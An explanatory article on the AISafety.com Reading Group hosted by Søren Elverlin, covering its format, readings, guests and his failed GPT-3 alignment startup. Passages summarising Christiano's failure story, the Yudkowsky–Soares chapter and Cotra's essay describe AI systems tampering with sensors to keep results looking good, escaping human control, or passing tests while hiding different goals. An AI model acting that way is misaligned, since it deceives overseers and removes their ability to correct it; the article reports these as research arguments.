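# The AISafety.com Reading Group, run by Søren Elverlin since 2016

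## What is the reading group, and how does it run?

The AISafety.com Reading Group is an online group that discusses one text on artificial intelligence (AI) safety at each meeting. Søren Elverlin, a Danish software developer, has hosted it since 2016 or the first weeks of 2017. Meetings begin with a summary of the text, which Elverlin posts on YouTube, and continue with a discussion among the attendees. By autumn 2025 the group had reached its 328th meeting.

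AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, but people differ on which harms it includes. *SURE* (2026), a framework for building trustworthy AI, covers hate speech, social bias and misinformation, which large language models (AI systems that learn to predict text) can pick up from their training data. The reading group is mostly concerned with the danger that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call the prevention of such dangers "AI existential safety", which they define to cover risks from AI that matter morally at least as much as human extinction. AI alignment is the narrower problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. It matters most for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because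 people might be unable to stop or correct such a system if its goals were wrong.

According to *About us*, AISafety.com's team page, Elverlin read the "Sequences" in 2014 and set out to verify whether the risk from AI was real. The Sequences are a long series of essays on reasoning and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and persistently about the dangers of superintelligence. They became the founding texts of LessWrong, a web forum where much of the writing on alignment appears. Elverlin founded AI Safety Danmark, a Danish association, in 2016 and bought the domain AISafety.com the next year. The reading group, a company and a directory of AI safety resources have since used the name.

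In *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (2023), Elverlin, the group's regular presenter, recalls that in early 2021 he was getting ready to leave a "comfortable software development job" for AI safety, and that he did not feel competent to work on technical alignment directly. The group was at least four years old by then.

### The start

In late January 2017, Elverlin invited LessWrong readers to join a weekly AI safety reading group he was hosting. He linked to a Danish website that listed what the group had covered so far. At the next meeting, on Wednesday 1 February, the group planned to discuss a paper by Kaj Sotala on how quickly superintelligence could develop.

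So the group was already running before February 2017, but no dated record or video of a first session has turned up. The founding of AI Safety Danmark makes 2016 a plausible earliest year, because the association and the group are closely linked. *Communities*, AISafety.com's list of places to discuss AI safety, lists AI Safety Danmark as the host of a regular online reading group. The group met weekly and had a list of past readings by January 2017, so it most likely began before the new year, but the month is unknown.

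The group's current name cannot be older than the AISafety.com domain. Elverlin's January 2017 invitation did not name the group. His 2019 post was titled *AI Safety Reading Group*, and by January 2020 he was using the current name, in *Q and A with Stuart Russell in AISafety.com Reading Group*.

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with superintelligence, sponsored an earlier reading group on the same subject on LessWrong. That group discussed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in weekly written threads and ended after 29 threads, when it finished the book. Elverlin's group holds live discussions and picks new texts as it goes, so it has no fixed end.

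### A session from start to finish

The running order has hardly changed. An early version of it stands on the group's page at the Effective Altruism Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, which dates from the years when the group met on Skype. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with the time and money they have.)

Meetings start with small talk, followed by what Elverlin calls a "presentation round", in which the participants introduce themselves. The host then summarizes the text for roughly 20 minutes. The participants discuss the article and the subject in general, and before they leave they decide what to read next. Elverlin's 2025 announcement, *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, describes the same sequence, except that the summary now takes about half an hour.

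In 2017 Elverlin published slides before each meeting and then presented the article so that, as he explained, people could come even if they had not read it. Most reading groups require the reading, but making it optional suits a group that meets on a weekday evening and often discusses long technical texts. However, a participant who has only heard the summary is discussing the text as Elverlin understood it, and only someone who has read the text is in a position to notice if he has misread a step in the argument.

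Because the group chooses its next text at the end of each meeting, it has no syllabus. Newcomers can join at any time without having missed the start of a course, and the group can take up a new paper or book within a meeting or two of its release. But the texts aren't ordered from easier to harder, so someone who wanted to learn the field from the basics would have to work out the order for themselves.

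The format sometimes varies. A visiting author may give the presentation, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong was due to do in August 2019, or may only take questions, as was planned for the computer scientist Stuart Russell in January 2020. Session 328 was to open with a joint presentation by Elverlin and Petr, who had written a long critique of the chapter under discussion. The two had put "quite a bit of effort into trying to understand each other", Elverlin wrote, though they still disagreed about the conclusion. Some texts take more than one session. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elverlin told the writer of another critique that the group had spent two sessions on it and that he had recorded a paragraph-by-paragraph answer.

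### Where and when it meets

The group met on Skype in August 2019 and was still doing so in January 2020. Newcomers joined by adding Elverlin, the host and speaker, as a Skype contact. By autumn 2025 the group had moved to EA Gathertown, a virtual space where effective altruists also work alongside one another, and most of the coordination had moved to Discord, a chat service. *Communities* says the Discord server belongs to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer project that builds and maintains websites, including AISafety.com, and other digital infrastructure for people in AI safety. *Communities* still lists the group under Facebook, where AI Safety Danmark has a page. A newcomer in 2025 could therefore find the group through a shared venue and chat server, without first contacting Elverlin.

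The meeting time has changed less than the venue. Elverlin gave it as 19:45 UTC in February 2017 and January 2020, 18:45 UTC in August 2019, and 20:45 Central European Time in 2025. Allowing for summer time, these are all 20:45 in Denmark. That is late morning in California and the middle of the night in East Asia, so the time mainly suits people in Europe, Africa and the Americas. The meeting day has changed once, from Wednesday to Thursday, between January 2020 and July 2021.

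How often the group meets is less clear. Elverlin described it as weekly in January 2017, and in August 2019 he wrote that it met on Wednesdays. When a reader later asked in a comment on *AI Safety Reading Group* whether it was still going, Elverlin replied that it was, "though at a bi-weekly schedule", and that the next session, on 8 July, would cover a story the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had published in 2021. "Bi-weekly" can mean twice a week, but "though" implies that meetings had become less frequent, so he must have meant once a fortnight.

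After that, the sources disagree about how often the group meets. In his announcements for sessions 327 and 328, both from autumn 2025, Elverlin writes that it meets "every Thursday". But *Media channels*, a page of the AISafety.com directory last updated on 11 March 2026, describes the meetings as fortnightly, as does the directory's *Communities* page. Elverlin leads the team behind the directory, so the discrepancy is unlikely to be an outsider's mistake.

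The group may have returned to weekly meetings for a while in 2025, but it seems more likely that "every Thursday" is stock wording. Elverlin used the same paragraph in both announcements, and its closing remark about choosing a paper for "the following week" was already on the group's page when it met on Skype. However, he revised the text to give the new venue and the longer summary, so he could also have corrected the meeting frequency. Fortnightly meetings are the better guess for 2026, but the frequency in autumn 2025 remains uncertain.

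### Counting the sessions

If the group began in July 2016, met weekly for five years, and then met every other week until the end of September 2025, it would have held about 260 weekly sessions and 110 fortnightly ones, or 370 in all. The session Elverlin announced around that time was number 327, about 43 fewer than this schedule would give.

Cancelled meetings could explain the difference, since the group probably skipped some holidays in nine years. But the difference could also come entirely from two unknown dates in the calculation: when the group first met and when it switched from weekly to fortnightly meetings. Counting only from 1 February 2017, the first meeting with a firm date, lowers the expected total by about 30 sessions. Elverlin's comment establishes only that the switch had happened by July 2021. If it happened a year earlier, the total falls by another 26. With both adjustments,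 the expected total is about 315, which is below the actual number.

| Assumed start | Fortnightly from July 2020 | Fortnightly from July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | about 345 | about 370 |
| February 2017 | about 315 | about 340 |

The shortfall therefore doesn't measure how often Elverlin cancelled a meeting. The count is too low for the group to have met every week throughout, since that would have produced at least 450 sessions by September 2025. It also makes a long return to weekly meetings before then less likely, because each extra year at that pace would add 26 sessions to the expected total and widen the shortfall in most versions of the calculation.

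Session 328, on a chapter of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the latest with a publicly recorded number. The group seems to have continued after that, since *Communities* rated its activity level as "active" in March 2026. Even if it met only every two weeks, it would have held about a dozen more sessions between the end of September 2025 and that March, so the total is probably somewhat higher by now.

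### What the group leaves behind

The group has built up two records, a list of readings and a YouTube channel. Elverlin was already keeping the list in January 2017, and by August 2019 a full list of the articles read was on AISafety.com.

According to the group's forum page, Elverlin's 2025 announcements and *Media channels*, the summary or presentation of the text goes online. None of them mentions publishing the discussion. One good reason to leave it out is that people may speak more freely about a half-understood paper when strangers won't be watching later, though Elverlin does not give that as his reason. Someone who knows the group only from YouTube gets Elverlin's or a guest's reading of a text and misses most of what the other participants made of it.

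The presentations are nonetheless used outside the channel. Volunteers at StampyAI, who also run a question-and-answer site on AI safety, maintain the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of some 14,000 documents from papers, books, blogs and videos that people can use to build question-answering systems. They list the reading group's channel as a source, along with that of Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos have a far larger audience. A system built on the dataset may therefore use Elverlin's talks to answer questions from people who have never heard of the group.

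Very little survives of sessions that have no recording. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, once took questions from the group and asked Elverlin not to upload the session. A reader who had missed it asked for notes in a comment on *AI Safety Reading Group*. Elverlin could offer the slides he had prepared, which had most of the questions but no answers, and said the group had not reached the last few questions. Another commenter reconstructed two of Drexler's replies from memory, and said that in one exchange Elverlin and Drexler seemed to have misunderstood each other.

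## What has the group read, and who has come to speak?

The group has held more than 300 sessions, but Elverlin has announced only a few of them on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Those sessions covered a forecast, a research agenda, a fictional account of how AI might go wrong, two books for general readers, and criticism of well-known arguments about superintelligence. They are a poor guide to how often the group reads each kind of text, because Elverlin had more reason to advertise a famous guest or a new book than an ordinary paper.

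### Readings from 2017 to 2021

On 1 February 2017, the group read *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016). Sotala asked how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily it could get there. He drew on research into human intelligence and how people become experts, then considered how far the findings apply to machines. Experts rely heavily on recognizing familiar patterns and on imagining the results of different actions, and Sotala thought AI could improve on humans in both. He accepted that prediction has real limits, but concluded that AI could still become substantially more intelligent than people.

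Speed is also central to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the group spent two sessions on an attack on its reasoning. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor reconstructs the book's argument from the premises that superintelligence will probably arrive within decades or centuries, that some such system will probably become too powerful for anyone on Earth to stop, and that it will then take most of the resources it can reach in the universe and use them in ways that conflict with human values. He adds further premises, including that safety work has a real chance of reducing the danger, to complete the argument that effective altruists should put a large share of their resources into AI safety.

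Fodor's main objection is that Bostrom changes what he means by "intelligence" from one step to the next. Sometimes it means the ability to do nearly all the mental tasks that humans can do. At other times it means a single quantity, rather like IQ, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Fodor rated how plausible four of Bostrom's outcomes would be under each meaning, but admitted the ratings were subjective.

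| Outcome | All human mental abilities | A single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Mastery of hacking, persuasion, research and other "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

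None of the meanings makes all four outcomes likely, which Fodor considers fatal to the argument.

Bostrom reasons that a machine better than humans at every mental task would also be better at building AI, so it could improve itself and then use its new abilities to improve itself faster. If intelligence is one number, I, that grows in proportion to its current level (dI/dt = kI, where k is a positive constant), it grows exponentially. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor explains that this matters so much to Bostrom because no institution would have time to react if a machine went from roughly human to vastly superhuman within days or hours. But if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no single I to put into the equation. Being good at something may not even help a machine get better at it. Playing chess well, for example, may have little to do with designing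 a better chess program.

One commenter answered that several abilities can also grow rapidly together if they reinforce each other. If the growth of each ability depends on the current levels of all of them, the commenter argued, growth becomes explosive when the eigenvalues of the matrix linking them (roughly, the growth rates of the system's basic patterns of change) are all positive. One positive eigenvalue would be enough for some mix of abilities to grow exponentially. Fodor accepted that this could happen, but replied that Bostrom hadn't argued for it, and that abilities might just as well hold each other back. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't show that fast self-improvement is unlikely, because that depends on how the abilities of real AI systems affect one another.

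Fodor's objection to absurd goals is weaker. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", a system's level of intelligence puts no real limit on its final goals, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Fodor thinks an agent able to ponder moral dilemmas and question its own desires would find reasons to give up such a goal. Commenters replied that some sociopaths have most ordinary human abilities, and that people with a talent for moral philosophy have still wanted terrible things. Fodor then allowed that the agent's goals might be "still in opposition to human values", as long as they weren't extremely narrow. This concedes a lot, because humans could lose everything to a machine with complicated goals just as easily as to one that only makes paperclips.

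On 14 August 2019 Stuart Armstrong was due to present his research agenda on how an AI could work out what a person wants. An AI can't infer this from behavior without assumptions about how people think. Someone who loses a game of chess, for example, may have wanted to lose or may just play badly. Humans make these assumptions instinctively but find them hard to spell out, so Armstrong expected developers would have to build them in deliberately. He proposed to start from how people privately judge imagined actions and events as better or worse. The AI would combine these judgments into a utility function, a single scale that ranks possible outcomes, while allowing for the preferences people have about their own preferences.

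The introduction to *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode on the agenda, describes the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers goals from behavior. The AI does most of the inferring, but humans have to supply the right assumptions, definitions and method for combining preferences. A reader of the agenda asked Armstrong how anyone could be confident that even an ideal version of the method would capture what people care about. He replied that much of the agenda was an argument that it would.

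Stuart Russell was due to answer questions on 8 January 2020 about his book *Human Compatible*. Russell thinks it is a mistake to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people can't write down everything they care about. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let someone switch it off, since that person may well know something the machine doesn't. But this works only if the machine interprets human behavior correctly, and Armstrong, whose session was five months earlier, had argued that doing so takes a great many assumptions.

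The text for 8 July 2021 was Paul Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a work of fiction. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. In the story, people hand over more and more of the economy and its defenses to AI systems trained to produce good-looking results. When something visibly goes wrong, they fix it and train the systems to avoid similar failures. This works well for a long time, although the world becomes harder for humans to understand. Eventually the systems take over the cameras and other sensors to keep the results looking good, and by then people can no longer regain control. Christiano presented this as a case where alignment is somewhat harder than he expected and society handles AI more competently than he expected. The story doesn't depend on one machine improving itself overnight, so Fodor's criticism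 of Bostrom would hardly apply to it.

Much less is known about the sessions over the next few years. In a forum comment, Elverlin recommended his presentation number 293 to someone doing similar work, but didn't name its subject. If the presentations are numbered by session and the group met every two weeks, that one dates from about mid-2024.

### The guests, and the session with Eric Drexler

Some of the people whose work the group read also came to speak. According to *AI Safety Reading Group*, the guests before Armstrong's visit included Eric Drexler, Rohin Shah, Matthijs Maas, Scott Garrabrant, Robin Hanson, Roman Yampolskiy, Vanessa Kosoy, Abram Demski and Paul Christiano. Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy are known for work on the mathematics of rational agents, while Shah and Christiano have worked on training AI systems to do what people want. Maas studies AI governance. Yampolskiy,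 a computer scientist, doubts that people could control a superintelligence.

Hanson, an economist, is much less worried than most of the others about a sudden takeover by one machine. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which Hanson doubted. Sotala later summarized the debate. By the time Hanson came to the reading group, he had been arguing about its favorite subject for years with Yudkowsky, one of the writers who had brought Elverlin into the field.

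Drexler also rejects the common picture of a superintelligence as a single mind-like agent with its own goals, though for different reasons. In a long report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, he started from how people make and use AI in practice. Developers build systems through research and development, and each system provides a service by carrying out certain tasks. AI research itself consists of tasks, so developers can automate more and more of it, and progress can speed up without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can together do whatever a superintelligence could, including developing new services. Companies could still build agents as one type of product, but nobody would need a self-modifying agent to get the benefits of advanced AI. He expected the services to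 bring risks of their own.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already made one of the main objections to this kind of view. He argued that AI tools tend to become agents, because a system that chooses its own actions is usually more capable and profitable than one that waits for instructions. If so, companies that began by selling services might end up building the agents Drexler thought they could do without. Elverlin put this objection on his slides for Drexler's session. He also had a question about why Drexler was optimistic about progress without theoretical breakthroughs, given the state of neural networks and deep learning.

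The forum reader who had missed the session found it hard to understand why Drexler wanted the recording kept offline, and asked for either a private copy or a written account. The reader reasoned that if the answers contained dangerous information, it would also be wrong to write them up in public. But if Drexler just didn't want people to hold him to impromptu remarks, someone could prepare a transcript for him to edit. Nobody posted a transcript in the thread or explained Drexler's reasons.

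The reader got one participant's memory of two answers. The participant recalled that Elverlin had treated the distinction between tools and agents as one between distributed and centralized processing. Drexler said these were different distinctions, but went on to discuss centralization, which he didn't think was particularly important. He said that even within one neural network, different processes become active for different tasks, and he was happy to call each of them a service. In the human brain such processes overlap, which he considered a design flaw. The participant thought they never got to the difference between tools and agents. If that is right, one of the best objections to Drexler's idea went unanswered, partly because of how Elverlin had put the question.

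On breakthroughs, Drexler reportedly repeated his view that AI would get better at particular tasks. A system good at counting the leaves on a tree would not be good at navigating a Mars rover, even if the same advanced learning algorithm had produced systems for both. The participant "couldn't identify any crisp arguments to support this". Large language models have since made that version of the claim look doubtful, because a single trained model can write software, translate and answer medical questions. Drexler may have put it more carefully than the participant remembered, but this can't be checked without the recording.

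### A book and its critics

In autumn 2025 the group discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Session 327 covered AI researcher Nina Panickssery's review of the book, and session 328 covered the book's fourth chapter and Petr Kašpárek's critique.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title literally. They predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics education program, traces this prediction to their conclusion that nobody really knows how to make an advanced AI act in line with human interests. Yudkowsky was already pessimistic in 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post from April Fool's Day that year in which he announced, ostensibly as a joke,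 that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". In the post, he also wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem.

The book's definition of intelligence deals with part of Fodor's complaint about Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict events and steer them toward a chosen outcome, and a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human at almost every kind of predicting and steering. Persuading people and hacking computers are ways of steering events, so a superintelligence would by definition have Fodor's "superpowers". The definition leaves open whether anyone could build such a mind and what it would want.

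In chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI toward a goal doesn't reliably produce an AI that has the goal. They mainly compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but it left people with a taste for sweetness rather than a desire to have as many descendants as possible, and people now use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that only coincided with helpfulness during training. Nobody would notice the difference until the AI had new options, as humans did once they could make sweeteners. The comparison is weaker to the extent that developers can test a model and correct its training along the way, since natural selection had no such foresight, but it is stronger if a capable model can pass the tests without sharing the developers' goals.

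### Do the host's views shape the sessions?

In forum comments, Elverlin has called the leading AI companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and estimated that delaying AI by five years would reduce existential risk by about ten percentage points. He has also accused the companies of behaving "strongly unethically". He has defended PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, because he thinks its potential impact easily outweighs its limited chances of success. When Christiano, a former guest of the group, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Elverlin wrote that such a position risked doing more harm than good unless there was some sign that the board could act as a real check on the company.

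He also admires the book that the group discussed in 2025. According to *Discussion notes If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, from another book discussion that he and Kašpárek both attended, Elverlin thought its presentation and proposed solutions were the best available. Its negative reception convinced him that communicating about AI safety is extremely difficult, which made him slightly more pessimistic. The more time Kašpárek spent on the book, the more problems he found with its arguments. The notes read like an automatic summary, so they may not give either view exactly.

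Despite these views, the reading group has engaged with critics. Hanson and Drexler both came to speak, the group spent two sessions on Fodor's critique, and participants have a say in what to read next. Elverlin probably has more influence once the group has chosen a text, because he usually gives the summary. He told Fodor that the critique raised "many interesting points", but it partly attacks the orthogonality thesis, which Elverlin has appealed to in a forum argument. Someone who watches Elverlin's recorded answer without reading Fodor is therefore learning about the critique from an opponent.

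The session with Kašpárek avoided this problem by letting the critic share the presentation. Elverlin's announcement exists in two versions. In what appears to be the earlier one, *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the topic was Kašpárek's critique, and Elverlin promised "a joint presentation / response". In the other, the topic was a point-by-point discussion of chapter 4, which was the main reading, and the critique was something participants "can have a look at".

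The change made the critique less prominent, but it may still have helped Kašpárek. Going through the chapter point by point let the group compare his objections with what Yudkowsky and Soares had written. Elverlin had also dropped the word "response", which had suggested that the host would have the last word. Fodor had no such role in the videos about his critique, and Drexler's exchange with Elverlin might have gone better if the two had prepared together, as Elverlin and Kašpárek did.

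## What has come of the group, and what does its organizer say?

The clearest result of the reading group is a company that failed. In 2021 the group discussed *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, an essay from that year by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Elverlin writes in *Retrospective* that the essay "inspired us to structure our efforts as a startup". The startup also involved Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos.

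Elverlin had started preparing to leave his software job in early 2021, when he began to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive sooner. The session therefore probably influenced what he did next more than whether he would work on AI safety. Only his own account connects the group to the company, but he names both the text and the decision, and he had little to gain by linking the group to a failure.

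### Cotra's argument

Cotra calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if it is, or could become, better than some group of people at a particular task. Her main example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on so much text about illness that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, so when someone described their symptoms, it tended to answer as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to work on getting the best advice out of such a model, even when the people training it knew less about medicine than the model had learned.

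Cotra saw this as a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. She wanted alignment researchers to be able to make progress the way engineers usually do, by building prototypes and improving them. If models were going to fail in serious ways, it would be better to find out while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The task had to have no simple scoring method. In the board game Go, a program can learn from wins and losses alone, so nobody has to judge its moves. Health advice, summaries and stories have no such score, so people have to judge them, and they may prefer an answer that sounds good to a better one.

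Cotra suggested testing solutions by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. Expert programmers could train a model to write short functions. People who can't program would then try to train another to the same standard, perhaps by having other models explain technical terms or by splitting the problem into smaller parts. Comparing the two would show how well the second group had done. A method that worked in many fields might keep working once models were better than every expert and there was nobody left to check against.

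One commenter doubted this would be easy, and compared the problem to drawing up a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter wrote that people have had this problem for centuries, and that an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually get a better contract. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might need new ideas, but thought trying it could help researchers find them.

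She was less sure how the work would help with an AI that behaves well during training and turns on people later. She expected that researchers could first study milder cases of such deception. This is plausible, but it only helps if researchers notice them.

### Selling automation to study GPT-3

Cotra wanted researchers to choose tasks where the model would be "genuinely useful", and this part of the essay led to the startup. Elverlin and his colleagues planned to use GPT-3 to automate some of a company's routine work. In exchange, the company would give them data for alignment research.

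When a commenter asked how business data would help, Elverlin said he had suspected that large language models had a general inability to reason strategically. If true, this would affect estimates of when such models would become dangerous, since an AI that can't plan around obstacles is much less of a threat. Some office work seemed to require a little strategy, and GPT-3 consistently failed to do that work the way people did.

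In his example, a customer asks whether a product can arrive by a certain date. The person handling the order sees that the company would just miss the date under its normal procedure, but that the sale would be very profitable. A human would probably bend the procedure, but Elverlin's team couldn't get GPT-3 to do so. They hoped that automating many such processes would show more exactly where its strategic reasoning failed.

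The plan differed considerably from Cotra's proposal. She wanted to draw out abilities that a model already had, while Elverlin was more interested in what GPT-3 couldn't do. His plan also had no equivalent of sandwiching. Another commenter compared the project to ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Elverlin agreed that the project might have been useful for evaluation, among other things, and noted that real business data is much messier than the evaluations he had seen ARC Evals use.

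Cotra had also considered the objection that her proposal sounded suspiciously like ordinary profit-seeking. She answered that the research she had in mind would rarely be the shortest route to a product. A startup has a strong reason to take that route, because it has to find paying customers before its money runs out.

### Money, secrecy and the first customer

In November 2021 Elverlin put the chance of success at 20%, and his colleagues agreed. He invested 420,000 Danish kroner (about $55,000) and took no salary, while the others received modest pay. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, gave the project another $50,000. In his application, Elverlin estimated a 60% chance of failure, which implies a 40% chance of success unless he allowed for results in between. He doesn't say when he applied, so he may also have changed his mind. He did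 become more confident in spring 2022, when the company found its first customer.

He tried to keep the company as quiet as possible because of what he calls a "strong deontological aversion to increasing AI capabilities", meaning that he thought it was wrong in itself to help make AI more powerful, even if some good might come of it. The secrecy made it much harder to raise money and find customers. It also addressed a risk in Cotra's proposal, since she had conceded that impressive demonstrations could attract more investment in AI. Elverlin was similarly strict in a forum comment about how likely a catastrophe would have to be before building human-level AI became unacceptable. He argued that this question was morally the same as asking what share of the world's population one was willing to kill, on average.

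Elverlin reached the first customer, a large company that wanted to stay anonymous, through a personal contact. It paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, an Outlook add-on that checked Word documents whose layout varied slightly. The project took longer than expected, but the customer was very satisfied. A full year at that price would have brought in less than $16,000, while Elverlin and the fund had put in about $105,000. The project also produced none of the data the team wanted.

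That was supposed to come from a larger project for the same customer, in which several versions of GPT-3 would sort the emails in a shared mailbox and pass tasks to the right people. The team knew less than it had thought about some of the technology, including the login software, and hiring consultants only partly helped. The customer's own automation department also wanted to be the intermediary between the startup and the software's users. Elverlin objected unsuccessfully, and soon afterwards found that the department had started a competing project.

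The team was shrinking too. Miles had left on good terms once the first contract made his role unnecessary, and Aris was offered a PhD position about half a year later. That left Elverlin and Erdogan, with a little help from two others.

### Why the company closed

Elverlin decided to stop in mid-April 2023, after 18 months. He says he did so because the customer wasn't going to commit to the larger project, Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office, and the data no longer looked useful for alignment.

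The customer's staff had liked the software when the team presented it. But the person responsible for the purchase said he had no time to decide, and after a month of delays Elverlin correctly concluded that the company would choose its internal project. Microsoft probably would have offered less customization than the startup, but Elverlin doubted he could make a profit competing with Microsoft.

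The third reason matters most for alignment. Experiments with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, suggested that GPT-3's failures came from its limited general abilities and had little to do with strategy. Elverlin now calls his theory "falsified". One model that can do something is enough to refute the claim that language models in general can't. But the team couldn't have confirmed the theory with GPT-3 alone, because they couldn't have told a weakness of language models from a weakness of that particular one. The most informative experiment was to test a better model, and they could have waited for one without a company.

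A commenter suggested that the founders could have tested the business idea by first doing the customer's work by hand, since a business mostly cares that its problem gets solved. Elverlin thought this might have been feasible, although speed was a big part of what he was selling. He said he could have told the customer to expect slower service for the first couple of months, and "we plausibly could have failed faster, which is highly desirable".

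The founders would have learned little about GPT-3 by doing the work by hand, but they would have had a record of how people handled the same cases, which they needed for comparison. Doing so might also have exposed the conflict with the automation department before they had worked on software for months. Another commenter thought the effort was too small, because investors expect a successful startup to be ambitious and raise a lot of money. That advice would have been hard to follow for someone who wanted as little attention as possible.

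Elverlin blames himself for some of what went wrong. He did a disproportionate share of the work and considers finding customers his weak point. He thinks it was foreseeable that there would be obstacles, even if each one was hard to predict. He also believes he learned a great deal.

### What Elverlin says about the reading group

The retrospective is about the company and mentions the reading group only as the place where the founders studied Cotra's essay. The startup's failure is weak evidence about whether the group is worthwhile, since a good discussion can still lead to a bad business plan. Elverlin doesn't say whether anyone in the session raised doubts about the plan.

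He doesn't seem to have written a similar assessment of the group, and there is no known anniversary post or interview in which he discusses what it has achieved or whether he would run it differently. The closest is a forum comment in which Elverlin says he is "practicing how to give good presentations and introductions to AI Safety" and points to his YouTube channel. If he means the group's presentations, he values them partly as practice, which he could get even with a small audience.

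In another comment, Elverlin gave a 5% chance that nothing dramatic would happen with AI before 2031. In that case, he was 80% certain that he would dramatically reduce his involvement in AI safety. The group might not survive that decision, since it has depended on him as host and usual speaker.

### The dataset, the directory and the conferences

The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* includes transcripts from the group's channel, which is the best evidence that someone outside the group found its presentations useful. The dataset's maintainers don't say how many they took, but even one for each of the 328 sessions up to autumn 2025 would make up only about 2% of its 14,271 documents.

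Volunteers have used the dataset to build a chatbot that answers questions about AI safety for newcomers and researchers. Nobody has published figures on how often its answers draw on the reading group. Elverlin's summaries might be easier to understand than the original papers, but the dataset also includes many of the papers and forum posts that such groups read, so the chatbot could often find the same ideas without the group. In 2022 the researchers who first assembled the dataset used it to map the main areas of alignment research. That analysis used only research papers and posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, so it doesn't show any influence from the group's videos.

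The AISafety.com directory is a larger project but is less closely connected to the group. It collects courses, jobs, events, funders and communities for people who want to work on AI safety. Elverlin works on the software behind the site. At first he paid for the project himself and relied heavily on volunteers. According to *About us*, it now runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for one full-time and one quarter-time employee. More than 30 volunteers have also contributed.

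The directory shares a name and an organizer with the reading group, but several of its lists began as separate efforts at the volunteer project Alignment Ecosystem Development. Two of the main team members, Bryce Robertson and Melissa Samworth, date their interest in AI safety to 2023, and neither mentions the reading group in their short biography. Robertson was reacting to GPT-4, and closed his video agency to work on AI safety full time. The directory may well help the group more than the group helped it, because newcomers can learn about the meetings from its page *In-person AI safety communities*.

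Elverlin was also the contact for *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI—Community Conference*, held in Brøndby, near Copenhagen, Denmark, on 25 October 2025. A local meetup group for readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in reasoning and AI, organized the conference. The program included a half-hour presentation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the reading group had discussed weeks before. He was again the contact for *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI—Conference*, at the same address on 28 February 2026, and the meetup group announced *Copenhagen ACX Risk from AI Conference* (2026) the next day.

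A more formal event, the *Danish AI Safety Conference*, was planned for a Saturday in late August 2026. The announcement describes it as the first national conference in Denmark on catastrophic and existential risks from AI, following three smaller gatherings. It had room for 60 people and was to cover technical research and policy, with a keynote by Rasmus Herlo of the University of Copenhagen. In June, the registration page showed 17 people signed up.

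The conference had the same venue as the earlier gatherings, so Elverlin may well have helped organize it. However, neither the announcement nor the registration page names an organizer or mentions the reading group. If some people attend both the conference and the reading group, this could simply be because few people in Denmark work on AI safety.

### Would attendance figures settle it?

Elverlin doesn't give attendance or viewing figures in his announcements, and nobody seems to have tracked what former participants did next. Aris's PhD offer is one of the few later career steps recorded for anyone connected with the group, but Elverlin doesn't say what the PhD was about or whether the group had anything to do with it.

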